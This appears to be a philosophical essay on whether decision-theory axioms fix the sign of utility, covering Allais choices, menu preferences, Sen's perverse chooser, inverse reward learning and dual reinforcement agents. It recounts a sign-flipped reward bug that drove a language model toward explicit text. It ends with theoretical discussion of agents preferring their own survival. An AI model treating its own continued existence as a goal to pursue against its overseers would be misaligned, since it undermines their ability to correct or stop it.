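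The usual Allais choices conflict with the third step. Let A again be a certain €1 million and B a 10/11 chance of €5 million, and suppose someone has an 11% chance of reaching a choice between them. They plan to choose A if they will otherwise get €1 million (option 1), and B if they will otherwise get nothing (option 4). But the choice they reach is the same in both cases, so someone who only looks ahead must depart from one of the plans. Someone with the reversed preferences plans to choose B in the first case and A in the second, and has the same problem.

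Hammond proves that a family of preferences, one for each possible event, fits such a rule if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and a form of the sure-thing principle. All of these conditions are sign-invariant, so if a family of preferences satisfies them, the reversed family does too.

We can also check the premises individually. Grilo's *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (2026) summarizes the premises of Hammond's 1988 paper of the same name, and Hammond endorsed the summary. The first three premises lead to the conditions above. Adding continuity gives expected utility, and adding state-independence, with some further assumptions, gives subjective probabilities.

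| Premise | Requirement | Why reversal preserves it |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | If two trees make the same results available, acceptable behaviour leads to the same results in both. | The lowest-ranked results are also the same in both trees. |
| Consistency | Behaviour at a node depends only on the tree ahead. | The tree ahead does not change. |
| Unrestricted domain | The rule covers every finite tree. | A finite set of results has a worst member as well as a best one. |
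| Continuity | Small changes in probabilities do not abruptly make an acceptable option unacceptable. | The condition restricts how preferences change with probabilities, in either direction. |
| State-independence | A state that does not affect what the agent receives does not affect its choice. | Its ranking is reversed in the same way in every state. |

Hammond's 2022 version describes the agent as avoiding predictably regrettable consequences, but "regrettable" means worse by the agent's own ranking. In an example he borrows from Savage, a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for $93.85, which seems small next to the price of the car. The man then realizes that he would not pay $93.85 for a radio if he already had the car. With his preferences reversed, he would decline the radio when buying the car and then want to buy it afterwards, which is just as inconsistent.

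Hammond's argument supports completeness less than it supports independence. The rule must always accept something, so if an agent cannot compare two options and picks one arbitrarily, the theorem counts the agent as indifferent between them. The result therefore concerns how we can represent behaviour and does not show that a decision-maker must be able to rank every option, as noted in the discussion under Grilo's post.

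A critic of independence can also reject the consistency premise. The post *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* argues that giving up independence does not by itself make an agent inconsistent. For example, the Allais chooser could make a plan and stick to it, even if they would choose differently when considering only the rest of the tree. This violates Decision-Tree Separability, because their choice depends on prizes they can no longer win. If sticking to the plan is reasonable for them, it is equally reasonable for someone with the reversed preferences.

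For an agent that does not maximize expected utility, negating the utilities can remove a conflict between plans and later choices. The cautious agent described earlier, with r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, €1 million and €5 million, prefers option 1 to option 2 at the start. At the node, however, it values B at about 1.65 and A at 1, so it wants to switch to B. If its preferences are reversed, it wants to switch to A instead. But if its utilities are negated, it prefers A at the node and the options with A in both Allais pairs, so it has no reason to switch in either tree. It still violates independence elsewhere, so by Hammond's theorem its plans and later choices must conflict in some other tree.

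*Rational choice* sets a weaker test than Hammond's. It requires only that an agent's choices in a tree never lead to an outcome the agent would have rejected in a direct choice among all the outcomes available. Someone who wants exactly one glass of wine but always takes a second when it is offered fails this test. At a party where they can accept one glass and then another, they end up with none or two, and if they foresee this they would rather commit to one. The essay rejects a test based on "objectively worse" outcomes because Satan would welcome them. Its own test uses the agent's choices as the standard, without specifying anything that every agent must want.

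### The value of a menu

The agents in the coin-toss tree made the same first move because tossing gave them further choices. A menu isolates this effect. *Preference for Commitment* (Dean 2022) describes the standard approach, which assumes that the agent will later choose the best option on the menu, so the menu is worth the highest utility it contains, max u.

The negated agent will choose the option with the highest value of −u, which is the one with the lowest value of u. For this agent, the menu is worth −min u. Reversing the original preference over menus instead gives each menu the value −max u. Suppose an agent must choose between two menus, with options labelled by their original utilities:

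| Agent | Value of {0, 10} | Value of {4} | Preferred menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 4 | {0, 10} |
| Negated agent | 0 | −4 | {0, 10} |
| Reversed preference over menus | −10 | −4 | {4} |

Both agents choose the menu {0, 10}, the original agent to get the 10 and the negated agent to get the 0. The two kinds of negation differ here, even though the agent maximizes expected utility, because negating u also changes what the agent later chooses from the menu.

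Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studies preferences that satisfy the axiom that a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it. An agent who values each menu at max u satisfies this axiom, because adding an option cannot lower max u. Negating the utility of each option and recomputing the menu values preserves the axiom, because adding an option cannot lower the new value, −min u, either. Reversing the agent's original ranking of menus violates the axiom, because {4} then ranks above {4, 10}.

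The axiom becomes more interesting when agents are unsure what they will want. In an example from *Preference for Flexibility and Dynamic Consistency*, Jane decides at 11 a.m. where to have a drink that evening, and the places differ only in what they serve. To add some numbers, suppose the evening is equally likely to be cold or warm. Tea has utility 6 on a cold evening and 1 on a warm one, and beer has utility 2 on a cold evening and 8 on a warm one.

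| Menu | Jane | Negated agent | Reversed preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea only | 3.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| Beer only | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| Both | 7 | −1.5 | −7 |

Jane wants both drinks on the menu so that she can have tea if it is cold and beer if it is warm. The negated agent also wants both, so that it can do the opposite. But the reverse of Jane's preference over menus ranks the menu with both drinks last.

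*Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) shows that this reversed preference still fits a coherent model. The agent chooses between menus of lotteries as though it were considering several possible future preferences, called subjective states. It values a menu by taking the highest utility available in each state, multiplying it by that state's weight and adding up the results. Such a model exists if and only if the preference over menus satisfies completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and the agent is not indifferent between all menus. If the preference also satisfies Kreps's axiom, all the weights are positive.

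Reversing the preference over menus changes the sign of every weight but does not change the possible future preferences. The negated agent instead keeps Jane's positive weights and has the opposite future preferences. Dekel and colleagues interpret a positive weight as a desire for flexibility and a negative one as a desire for commitment, because an agent with a negative weight prefers its future self to get less of what it will want. *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite choice settings* (Gorno, 2016) obtains a similar representation without lotteries, while relaxing Kreps's two main axioms.

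### Reasons to prefer a smaller menu

An agent has the reversed preference over menus if it ranks outcomes by −u now but expects to choose by u later. It then values {4, 10} at −10 because it expects to take the 10. Such an agent can sensibly pay to have fewer options, so Kreps's axiom is not a plausible requirement for every rational agent. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) cites temptation and regret as reasons for commitment.

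Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, imagine someone who prefers a vegetarian lunch in the morning but craves a hamburger at lunchtime. The person may prefer a menu without the hamburger even if they would resist it, because resisting has a cost. In the model, u represents the morning ranking and v represents temptation, and a menu is worth

max(u + v) − max v.

The person chooses the option with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the highest v on the menu minus the v of the chosen option.

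The standard assumption is that adding a worse menu B to A makes no difference: if A ≽ B, then A ∼ A ∪ B, where A ∪ B is the menu containing the options from both. Gul and Pesendorfer replace this with Set Betweenness, which requires that if A ≽ B, then A ≽ A ∪ B ≽ B. Negating utility reverses these rankings, which gives the same axiom with A and B exchanged. Negation changes the standard assumption, however, by making the combined menu only as good as the worse of the two.

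Since Gul and Pesendorfer's other axioms are also sign-invariant, the reversal of a preference in their model must fit the model too. It does so with morning utility −u and temptation u + v, because

max(−u + u + v) − max(u + v) = max v − max(u + v).

For example, suppose the vegetarian dish has u = 5 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 0 and v = 3. The vegetarian menu is worth 5, the hamburger menu 0, and the menu with both 2, because the person eats the vegetarian dish but loses 3 units of utility by resisting the hamburger. Under the reversed preference, these menus are worth −5, 0 and −2. A person with that preference prefers the hamburger in the morning, is tempted by the vegetarian dish at lunch, and loses 2 units of utility by resisting it.

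If we instead negate u but not the craving v, the person wants the hamburger both in the morning and at lunchtime. The temptation no longer conflicts with their values, so adding the vegetarian dish to the hamburger menu does them no harm. If the craving is part of their values, as caution may be, we should negate v as well, and the conflict returns.

### Free information

Information is valuable for much the same reason as a larger menu. In a 1967 paper, I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that will use it to make a decision. The theorem applies if the agent maximizes expected utility, updates its probabilities on what it learns, and does not change the outcomes merely by learning.

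An agent without information chooses the act with the highest average utility. If it receives a message before choosing, it can pick the best act given that message. It could also ignore the message and choose the original act, so information cannot lower its average utility. The same reasoning applies to −u.

Suppose an agent can choose either a ticket with utility 10 if it rains and 0 otherwise, or a sure outcome with utility 4. The chance of rain is 1/2, and a perfect forecast is available for free.

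| Agent | Without the forecast | With the forecast | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Negated agent | −4 | −2 | 2 |
| Reversed preference over information | −5 | −7 | −2 |

With the forecast, the original agent takes the ticket only if it will rain, and the negated agent takes it only if it will not. The last agent ranks the two situations in reverse, so it would rather not hear the forecast. The claim that free information is never unwelcome can therefore fail when preferences over information are reversed, but it holds for both u and −u.

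The original and negated agents gain the same amount from the forecast because there are only two options. The original agent picks the option with the higher original utility, and the negated agent picks the other. The two utilities have the same average sum with or without the forecast, because information does not change either option's average utility. So the forecast raises the average original utility of the first agent's choice by as much as it lowers that of the negated agent's choice, and this drop is the negated agent's gain. If we add a sure outcome with utility 9, the original agent gains only 0.5 from the forecast, because 9 is already close to the best it can do. The negated agent never chooses the new option, so it still gains 2.

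Good's theorem can fail for agents that do not maximize expected utility. Suppose the cautious agent from the Allais choices can learn whether its ticket is among the first 11 before choosing between options 1 and 2. If it is, the agent will prefer B, as it did at the node in the tree, and so choose option 2, although beforehand it prefers option 1. Unless it can stick to its original plan, it would rather not know. An agent with the reversed preferences also avoids this information, but the negated agent has no reason to, since it chooses A either way.

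### Discounting the future

An exponential discounter multiplies utility by the same factor δ for each period of delay. With δ = 0.9, an outcome with utility 10 today is slightly better than one with utility 11 tomorrow, which has a discounted value of 9.9. Delaying both outcomes by a year shrinks their values in the same proportion, so the agent's preference does not change as the dates approach.

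Negating u changes the signs of the discounted utilities and leaves δ unchanged. The negated agent prefers −9.9 to −10, so it chooses the outcome tomorrow. It is as patient as the original agent and is postponing something it dislikes, but an observer who assumed that it liked both outcomes might conclude that it was more patient. A requirement to prefer good things sooner, by one's own ranking, would apply to both agents, but a requirement to prefer money sooner would favour one of them.

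A hyperbolic discounter's weights fall steeply at first and more slowly later. Suppose an outcome t days away has weight 1/(1 + t), and the agent must choose between utility 10 on day 10 and utility 15 on day 11.

| When the agent compares them | 10 on day 10 | 15 on day 11 | u prefers | −u prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0.91 | 1.25 | 15 on day 11 | 10 on day 10 |
| Day 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 on day 10 | 15 on day 11 |

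The original agent plans to wait for the larger reward but takes the smaller one when it becomes available. The negated agent plans to accept the smaller burden on day 10 but then puts it off and suffers the larger one. Both are dynamically inconsistent, although we might call the first impatient and the second a procrastinator.

Gul and Pesendorfer trace the study of commitment in such cases to Robert Strotz's 1955 work. On day 0, the original agent wants to remove the day 10 option from its menu, and the negated agent wants to remove the day 11 option. Kreps's axiom fails for both because neither expects to choose by its current preferences.

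### Long-run averages

An agent that cares equally about every period cannot simply add up utilities forever, since the total may be infinite. It could instead use the long-run average utility per period, but the running average may not converge. For example, suppose a stream gives utility 1 for one period, 0 for two periods, 1 for four, 0 for eight, and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. The running average at the end of each block of ones approaches 2/3, while at the end of each block of zeros it is 1/3, so it never converges.

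A cautious agent can value the stream at the lower limit of its running averages, here 1/3, which is the largest number such that the averages eventually stay above any given smaller number. The upper limit, here 2/3, is the smallest number such that the averages eventually stay below any given larger number. Negating u swaps the two limits and reverses their signs, so the lower limit of −u is minus the upper limit of u.

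| Agent | Alternating blocks | 1/2 in every period | Preferred stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (lower limit of u) | 1/3 | 1/2 | constant |
| Reversed preference (upper limit of −u) | −1/3 | −1/2 | blocks |
| Negated agent (lower limit of −u) | −2/3 | −1/2 | constant |

The lower limit satisfies an axiom about averaging streams that the upper limit violates. If two streams are equally good, the axiom requires a third stream that pays their average in every period to be at least as good as either. For example, exchanging the ones and zeros in the block stream gives another stream with the same lower limit of 1/3 and upper limit of 2/3. Averaging the two streams gives a constant 1/2, which is better than either stream under the lower limit but worse under the upper limit. The axiom resembles uncertainty aversion, with periods in place of states.

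The difference disappears whenever the running averages converge, because the lower and upper limits are then equal. In a dynamic programming problem with finitely many states, the running averages of expected reward converge under every stationary policy. Negating the rewards therefore exactly reverses the ranking of those policies, even for an agent that uses the lower limit.

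## From preference to choice

The axioms constrain how an agent ranks its options. To get from a ranking to an action, decision theorists add the rule that an agent chooses, from any menu, an option it ranks at least as high as every other. Negating the utility function reverses the ranking, so an agent that followed this rule and keeps making the same choices now chooses an option it ranks lowest. This breaks the rule unless the agent is indifferent between everything on the menu.

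This rule gives utility its sign. Suppose we know that either u or −u represents an agent's preferences, but not which. The four 1944 axioms don't determine the answer, because the rankings that u and −u represent both satisfy them. We have to see which end of the scale the agent chooses from and assume that this end is the top.

### Best, worst and second-best

Take the utilities 0, 4 and 10 for losing €100, breaking even and winning €100, and compare five rules for choosing among these outcomes:

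| Rule | From all three | From losing and breaking even | From breaking even and winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize u | winning | breaking even | winning |
| Minimize −u | winning | breaking even | winning |
| Maximize −u | losing | losing | breaking even |
| Minimize u | losing | losing | breaking even |
| Choose the second-best by u | breaking even | losing | breaking even |

Maximizing −u and minimizing u give the same choices from every menu. An agent with inverted values therefore behaves like one that has ordinary values but always chooses the option it values least.

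Economists often start from choices and ask whether any preference could explain them. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) sets out several conditions for this. One of the weakest is Chernoff's condition, under which an agent that chooses x and rejects y never chooses y after options are added to the menu. An agent that always chooses the second-best option violates this condition. It chooses losing over breaking even, but chooses breaking even once winning is also available. An agent that always chooses the worst option satisfies the condition, because an option that is not the worst cannot become the worst when others are added.

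A much stronger condition, the congruence axiom, also rules out inconsistencies across a chain of menus. Marcel Richter proved in 1966 that an agent satisfies it if and only if some complete and transitive ranking puts the agent's choices at the top of every menu. Reversing that ranking puts the same choices at the bottom of every menu, so an agent satisfies the axiom if and only if we can describe it as always choosing the worst option. No test of this kind will therefore detect an agent that works against its own values.

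Choices over time also don't distinguish an agent that works against u from an agent with utility −u. In the decision tree from the last section, the agent chooses between a sure 4 and a coin toss. By u, the toss is worth 6.5 if the agent later takes the better outcomes and 0.5 if it takes the worse ones. An agent that knows it works against u values the toss at 0.5 and chooses it because that is worse than 4. The agent with −u also chooses the toss. If the agent working against u wrongly expects to take the outcomes that are better by u, it values the toss at 6.5 and takes the 4. An agent with −u that makes the same wrong prediction also takes the 4, because it values the toss at −6.5 and the 4 at −4.

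### Sen's consistent failure

*Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* distinguishes internal consistency of choice from maximizing an objective function, two features that economists have treated as essential to rational behaviour. According to the essay, the economist Amartya Sen criticized both.

In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), Sen describes a person who consistently does the exact opposite of what would bring about what they want and value. Offered three jobs, this person takes the one they would hate most, and if that job is withdrawn, they take the worse of the other two. Their choices satisfy Chernoff's condition and the congruence axiom, and could also satisfy independence. Sen thinks we could hardly call such a person rational.

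Sen's general claim in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) is that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. In *Is the Idea of Purely Internal Consistency of Choice Bizarre?* (1996), he concludes that the idea is bizarre. He lists strong independence and the sure-thing principle among the conditions at issue, but accepts that there are still practical reasons for using such conditions.

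The person who takes the hateful jobs seems irrational despite satisfying the conditions, but Sen also gives examples of people who violate them and seem sensible. A guest who likes apples better than pears takes a pear when the bowl holds only one apple, because it would be rude to take the last one. With two apples in the bowl, the guest takes an apple. This violates Chernoff's condition, since adding an apple leads the guest to choose something they had rejected. Someone who always did the opposite would take the last apple, but would take a pear when there were two apples. They would also violate the condition, but we would need a different explanation of their aims to make sense of their choices.

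A natural reply is that taking the last apple is a different option from taking one of two, so the guest is consistent. Bhattacharyya and colleagues develop a general method for redescribing options this way, and they think it supports Sen. We already have to know that the guest cares about manners to know which descriptions to use.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish goal rationality, which is having reasonable goals, from structural rationality, which is making coherent choices given one's goals. Their example of a possible failure of goal rationality is someone who, other things being equal, would choose to torture more of the animals around them. Sen's job-seeker has reasonable goals but chooses incoherently given them, while an agent with utility −u may have terrible goals and choose coherently. These two agents can make all the same choices, so even whether we judge an agent structurally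 rational depends on what we take its goals to be.

Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, separates two claims in Sen's work. The negative claim is that no formal condition on choice is compelling without exception. The positive claim is that such a condition is compelling only under assumptions about preference. Baccelli doubts the negative claim but thinks that Sen's examples, examined closely, strengthen the positive one. The job-seeker case depends only on the positive claim.

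Part of the difficulty is that "preference" has several meanings. In a 1977 passage quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Sen complains that economists give a person one ordering and expect it to reflect their interests, represent their welfare, summarize their idea of what should be done and describe their actual choices. If these are four separate rankings, we can reverse one and keep the others. The job-seeker's ranking by choice is the reverse of their ranking by aims, whereas an agent with inverted values has reversed both. We can't express this difference if we define preference as whatever explains choice.

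### Whether anyone could always act against their aims

Some philosophers would deny that Sen has described a possible person. Donald Davidson argued that we have to work out someone's beliefs, their desires and the meanings of their words together, from the same evidence, so we cannot first find out what they want and then check whether their behaviour serves it. We can work these out only by assuming that the person is mostly consistent and mostly right about the world, an assumption philosophers call the principle of charity. A charitable interpreter who watches somebody repeatedly take jobs they supposedly hate will conclude that they like those jobs.

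We could not identify a person who always acts against their aims by asking what they prefer, because speaking is also an action. Suppose this person loves coffee and wants others to know it. They order tea and say that they love tea, just as an honest tea lover would. Sen's description is easy to imagine because we picture a person whose words or facial expressions still serve their real aims while their other choices do not. Only some of that person's behaviour is reversed, and we can tell this from the rest.

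Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) gives a reason to think that perversity can only be partial. For Anscombe, the basic sign of wanting something is trying to get it. If so, we have no grounds for saying that someone wants coffee when nothing they do, in any circumstances, tends towards getting it. Even in ordinary weakness of will, we believe that a smoker who keeps smoking wants to quit because they also throw away cigarettes, make appointments and avoid certain friends.

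Anscombe also defends the older and stronger doctrine that people want things only under the guise of the good, meaning that they see something good in whatever they want. If someone says they want a saucer of mud but can mention nothing desirable about having it, we do not understand them. David Velleman rejects this doctrine in "The Guise of the Good" (1992). He thinks someone in a bitter or despairing mood can want a thing because it is bad. Anscombe had allowed that Milton's Satan can make evil his good, because he sees something good in his defiance. Velleman objects that such a Satan still loves the good.

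The dispute matters less for the sign of utility than one might expect, because fixing the sign requires only the weaker claim that people generally try to get what they want. Velleman's cases are consistent with that claim. His Satan sees nothing good in evil, but he wants it and tries to bring it about, so he is acting on inverted values, not against his values, and evil is at the top of the ranking that guides his choices.

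That claim gives a reason to doubt that a person could be perverse in everything, but it doesn't rule out a machine that is. Suppose one component of a machine estimates how much its owner would like each option, and another selects the option with the lowest estimate. The designer might have meant to serve the owner and made a mistake, or meant to annoy them. We can't tell from the first component what the machine itself wants, because its estimates could equally be called a loss, and engineers routinely minimize losses without working against anyone's values.

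### The negated planner

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) turn the difficulty into a formal result. They are interested in artificial systems that learn what people want by watching them. Their model of a person has two parts. The reward function R gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies what the person does in every situation, so the person's policy is p(R). The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes.

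The observer sees only the policy and has to work backwards to p and R. Without further assumptions, any reward function fits any policy, because the planner might ignore rewards altogether and always produce the same behaviour. The result about negation is more specific. Define the negated planner −p as the planner that first negates whatever reward function it receives and then does what p would do:

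−p(R) = p(−R).

If we give this planner the negated reward function, the two minus signs cancel:

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

A person who pursues R with planner p has the same policy as a person who pursues −R with planner −p. For example, let R be 1 for coffee and 0 for tea, and let p choose the action with the highest immediate reward. The first person chooses coffee. The second person's rewards are −1 for coffee and 0 for tea, and −p chooses the action with the lowest reward, which is also coffee.

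More observations cannot help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and can predict everything the person will do. Scientists usually prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well, but the paper's main point is that this does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. Given a program for the pair (p, R), we can get one for (−p, −R) by adding an instruction to negate both parts, and the same instruction also takes us back. So the lengths of the two shortest programs differ by no more than the length of that instruction, which is small in any reasonable programming language. A language could be rigged so that the single symbol 0 stands for one of the pairs, but then that pair would be simpler only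 because of the choice of language.

Simplicity favours some much stranger pairs of planner and reward function. A planner that ignores rewards, paired with a reward function that is zero everywhere, needs a program hardly longer than a description of the behaviour itself. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without claiming a proof, that any pair we would find reasonable is more complex because it has to specify the size of every human bias.

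They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about rewards or planners that no observation of behaviour could establish. They compare this to David Hume's point that what ought to be cannot be deduced from what is. People constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and these judgements often agree, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

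An obvious candidate is the assumption that people are fairly good at getting what they value, which is close to Davidson's charity. This assumption easily separates a sensible pair (p, R) from its negation (−p, −R), because if p is nearly perfect at pursuing R, then −p is nearly as bad as possible at pursuing −R. But it determines little beyond the sign of R. For example, we can't use it to tell whether someone who makes the usual Allais choices has miscalculated or really cares about certainty. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about which answer was rational and sometimes changed their minds.

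Given u, the negated planner −p by definition chooses what the negated agent chooses. For an expected-utility maximizer, this is the worst option, so maximizing −u is the same as minimizing u. The two differ for the cautious agent with r(p) = p². As we saw, this agent prefers a sure utility of 40 to a fair toss between 0 and 100, so its worst option is the toss, but the negated agent also takes the sure thing. If we knew that an agent was cautious in exactly this way, we could tell from this one choice whether it had inverted values or was acting against ordinary ones. We would need to know this beforehand, because a cautious agent acting against ordinary values takes the toss, and so does a bold agent with inverted values.

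### Noisy choice

Random mistakes can produce a similar pattern of choices. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a model in which an agent chooses each option with some probability. His choice axiom requires the ratio between the probabilities of any two options to be the same on every menu that contains both. Luce proved that choices satisfy the axiom if and only if we can give each option a positive weight v such that the probability of choosing it from a menu is v divided by the menu's total weight (Yellott, 1977, *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*).

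A softmax chooser, common in economics and machine learning, uses the weights v = eᵘ. Negating u replaces each weight v with 1/v, which is also positive, so the chooser still satisfies Luce's axiom. If coffee, tea and milk have weights 4, 2 and 1, negating u changes them to 1/4, 1/2 and 1.

We can also generate the original probabilities by adding noise to utilities. Each time the agent chooses, every option gets the value u + X, where X is drawn independently for each option from the same distribution, and the agent takes the option with the highest value. L. L. Thurstone proposed a similar model in 1927 with normally distributed noise. Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley showed that noise from the Gumbel (or double exponential) distribution gives exactly Luce's probabilities.

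We can now reverse the agent in two ways. We can negate the utilities and leave the noise alone, so that the agent chooses the option with the highest −u + X, which makes it the softmax chooser with −u. Or we can reverse the whole process, so that the agent chooses the option with the lowest u + X.

| Agent | Coffee | Tea | Milk | Tea-to-coffee ratio, all three drinks | Ratio without milk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
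| Original | 57.1% | 28.6% | 14.3% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Negated utilities | 14.3% | 28.6% | 57.1% | 2 | 2 |
| Whole process reversed | 10.5% | 28.6% | 61.0% | 2.73 | 2 |

The 10.5% is the probability that coffee has the lowest value, which happens when it beats neither tea nor milk. It beats tea with probability 4/6 and milk with probability 4/5. Adding these double-counts the cases where it beats both, so we subtract the probability of that, 4/7. The probability that it beats neither is therefore 1 − 4/6 − 4/5 + 4/7, or about 0.105. De Palma and Kilani's *Best, worst, and best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models* uses the same kind of identity to connect the probabilities of best and worst choices in general.

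The agent with the whole process reversed violates Luce's axiom, since its odds of choosing tea over coffee depend on whether milk is available. Luce discovered this and proved that, whatever distribution the noise has, the axiom cannot hold both for choosing the highest value and for choosing the lowest unless every option is equally likely. Yellott explains that taking the lowest value of u + X is the same as taking the highest value of −u − X, so reversing the process also reverses the noise. The Gumbel curve has a longer tail on the high side, so its mirror image is not a Gumbel curve. With two options, only the difference between the two draws matters, and its distribution is symmetric, so the last column of the table shows no discrepancy.

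Duplicates make the asymmetry more visible. Suppose we offer an agent several identical cups of each drink instead of one. Yellott proves that, among models of this type, only Gumbel noise ensures that the probability of ending up with a given drink stays the same. An agent that takes the lowest value loses this property. It takes milk 67% of the time when choosing between one tea and one milk, 73% with two cups of each, and 88% with ten of each.

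Yellott (1980), in *Generalized thurstone models for ranking*, considers people who rank options, sometimes from best to worst and sometimes from worst to best. He discusses a theorem by Henry Block and Jacob Marschak, which shows that three plausible assumptions can all hold only if the person is equally likely to choose any option. The assumptions are that noisy utilities produce both choices and rankings, that people rank by making a series of independent choices, and that the direction of ranking does not affect the probability of each order. With the weights above, the order coffee, milk, tea has a probability of 19.0% when the person starts with the best and 22.9% when they start with the worst. Yellott reports that for three options the difference never exceeds 5 percentage points, so it would be hard to detect in an experiment.

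If the noise X is symmetric, as Thurstone's is, X and −X have the same distribution, so negating the utilities has the same effect as negating both the utilities and the noise. But the agent's choices then violate Luce's axiom with either the original or the negated utilities. As with autodual and cautious rules, a decision process treats u and −u as mirror images exactly when it has no bias of its own.

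In principle, an observer could tell a noisy agent with inverted values from a noisy agent that acts against its values by offering it three drinks many times and checking how often it chooses milk. The first would choose it 57% of the time and the second 61%. But the observer again needs an assumption about the planner, namely that its noise is Gumbel noise. Without that assumption, 61% is equally good evidence of inverted values combined with mirror-image noise.

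### Dual agents and negative scores

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer does not know the rewards, but Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, consider agents that receive rewards as a signal from their environment. They ask what happens when an agent responds to the signal as if its sign were reversed. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and negative ones are punishments. The agent's behaviour can depend on everything that has happened so far, including past rewards.

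An agent's dual does what the original would do if every past reward had the opposite sign. An environment's dual responds to the past as the original would if every past reward had the opposite sign, and it also reverses the sign of each reward it gives. Taking the dual twice gives back the original.

Suppose an agent chooses between two buttons three times. It starts with the left button, stays with the same button after a reward and switches after a punishment. In the original environment, the left button gives a reward of 0.2 and the right button gives −0.2. The dual agent also starts with the left button, but it switches after a reward and stays after a punishment.

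| Agent | Total in the original environment | Total in the dual environment |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Dual | −0.2 | −0.6 |

Alexander and Hutter prove that the dual agent in the dual environment always earns the negative of what the original agent earns in the original environment, here −0.6 and 0.6. The two agents press the same buttons in the same order, with every reward reversed. If chance is involved, each possible history has the same probability as its mirror image. The theorem does not imply that the dual agent earns −0.6 in the original environment. It earns −0.2 there, because it has to find the punishing button first. But averaged over the two environments, the agents' earnings are still opposite, with 0.4 for the original agent and −0.4 for the dual agent.

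The same averaging gives a symmetric measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter had earlier proposed scoring an agent by its expected total reward across all computable environments, weighting each environment by 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of its shortest program, so that simpler environments count more. They allowed only rewards from 0 to 1. Alexander and Hutter also allow punishments, and restrict the measure to environments where every agent's expected total exists and lies between −1 and 1.

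The dual agent's score is minus the original's only if each environment has the same weight as its dual. Whether it does depends on the programming language used to measure program length, and an ordinary language need not have this property. In some languages, the shortest program describes an environment that gives every agent a reward of 1 whatever it does, and then every agent could have a positive score. Alexander and Hutter show how to repair any language, given a suitable way of encoding histories. They require every program to begin with one of two keywords, which determine whether its rewards are used as written or negated, so that an environment and its dual have programs of equal length. With such a language, an agent that ignores rewards scores exactly 0, because it is its own dual and any gain in one environment is cancelled by a loss in that environment's dual.

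A negative score means that the agent performs badly, tending to collect punishments across many environments. But an incompetent agent could not do this reliably. In a true-or-false test with 20 questions, someone who knows nothing gets about 10 right, and someone who gets all 20 wrong must know as much as someone who gets all 20 right. Alexander and Hutter therefore suggest that we might give an agent with a negative score "the benefit of the doubt", assume that it wants punishment and take the absolute value of its score. They regard the signed score as a measure of performance and the absolute value as a measure of the ability to reach extremes in either direction, and do not say which is better.

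The signed score uses a fixed scale that counts reward as good, whatever the agent pursues. Taking the absolute value amounts to applying the maximizing rule afterwards, because we look at which end of the scale the agent reaches and call that end its goal. This works for an agent that always pursues reward or always pursues punishment. But an agent that skilfully pursues reward in half of the environments and punishment in the other half could score close to 0 by both measures, like an agent that ignores rewards.

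Someone who knew that an agent's score was negative could make the agent useful by reversing the rewards it receives. However, Alexander and Hutter show that, for some symmetric languages, no program can determine from an agent's description whether its score is positive or negative.

Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI accidentally trained a language model on a reversed objective, as they report in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They intended to reward text that people rated highly and penalize text that strayed too far from natural language. A coding error flipped the sign of the reward, which alone would usually have produced gibberish. But the error also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model kept producing natural text while training pushed it toward the lowest ratings. Raters were instructed to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text,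 so the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the error only after training had finished.

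## Requirements about the agent's own survival and resources

If an agent values its own existence, negating its utility function gives an agent that would rather not exist. Many people feel that this preference must be irrational, since an agent that ends itself cannot pursue anything afterwards. If they are right, rationality includes a requirement that some utility functions meet but their negations violate.

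Suppose an agent's utility u is the number of years it will exist, and it must choose between two repairs. One guarantees 10 more years. The other gives 30 years with probability 1/2 and otherwise destroys the agent at once. The risky repair has an expected utility of 15, so the agent chooses it. For an agent with utility −u, the repairs have expected utilities of −10 and −15, so it prefers the guaranteed 10 years. If it can also end itself immediately, it does that instead, because that has a utility of 0.

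If an agent prefers to exist for longer, the negated agent prefers to exist for less time. The negated agent still maximizes expected utility, so its preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. It is also dynamically consistent, because if its attempt to end its existence fails, it will want to try again. The original agent, by contrast, might have no best option if there is no limit on how long it could exist. A requirement to prefer existing for longer would exclude the negated agent, but that requirement is the same as fixed-scale dominance, with years in place of money.

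### The value of being dead

An agent that receives rewards over time may have no explicit preference about its own existence. Whether it tries to survive then depends on how the value of death compares with the rewards.

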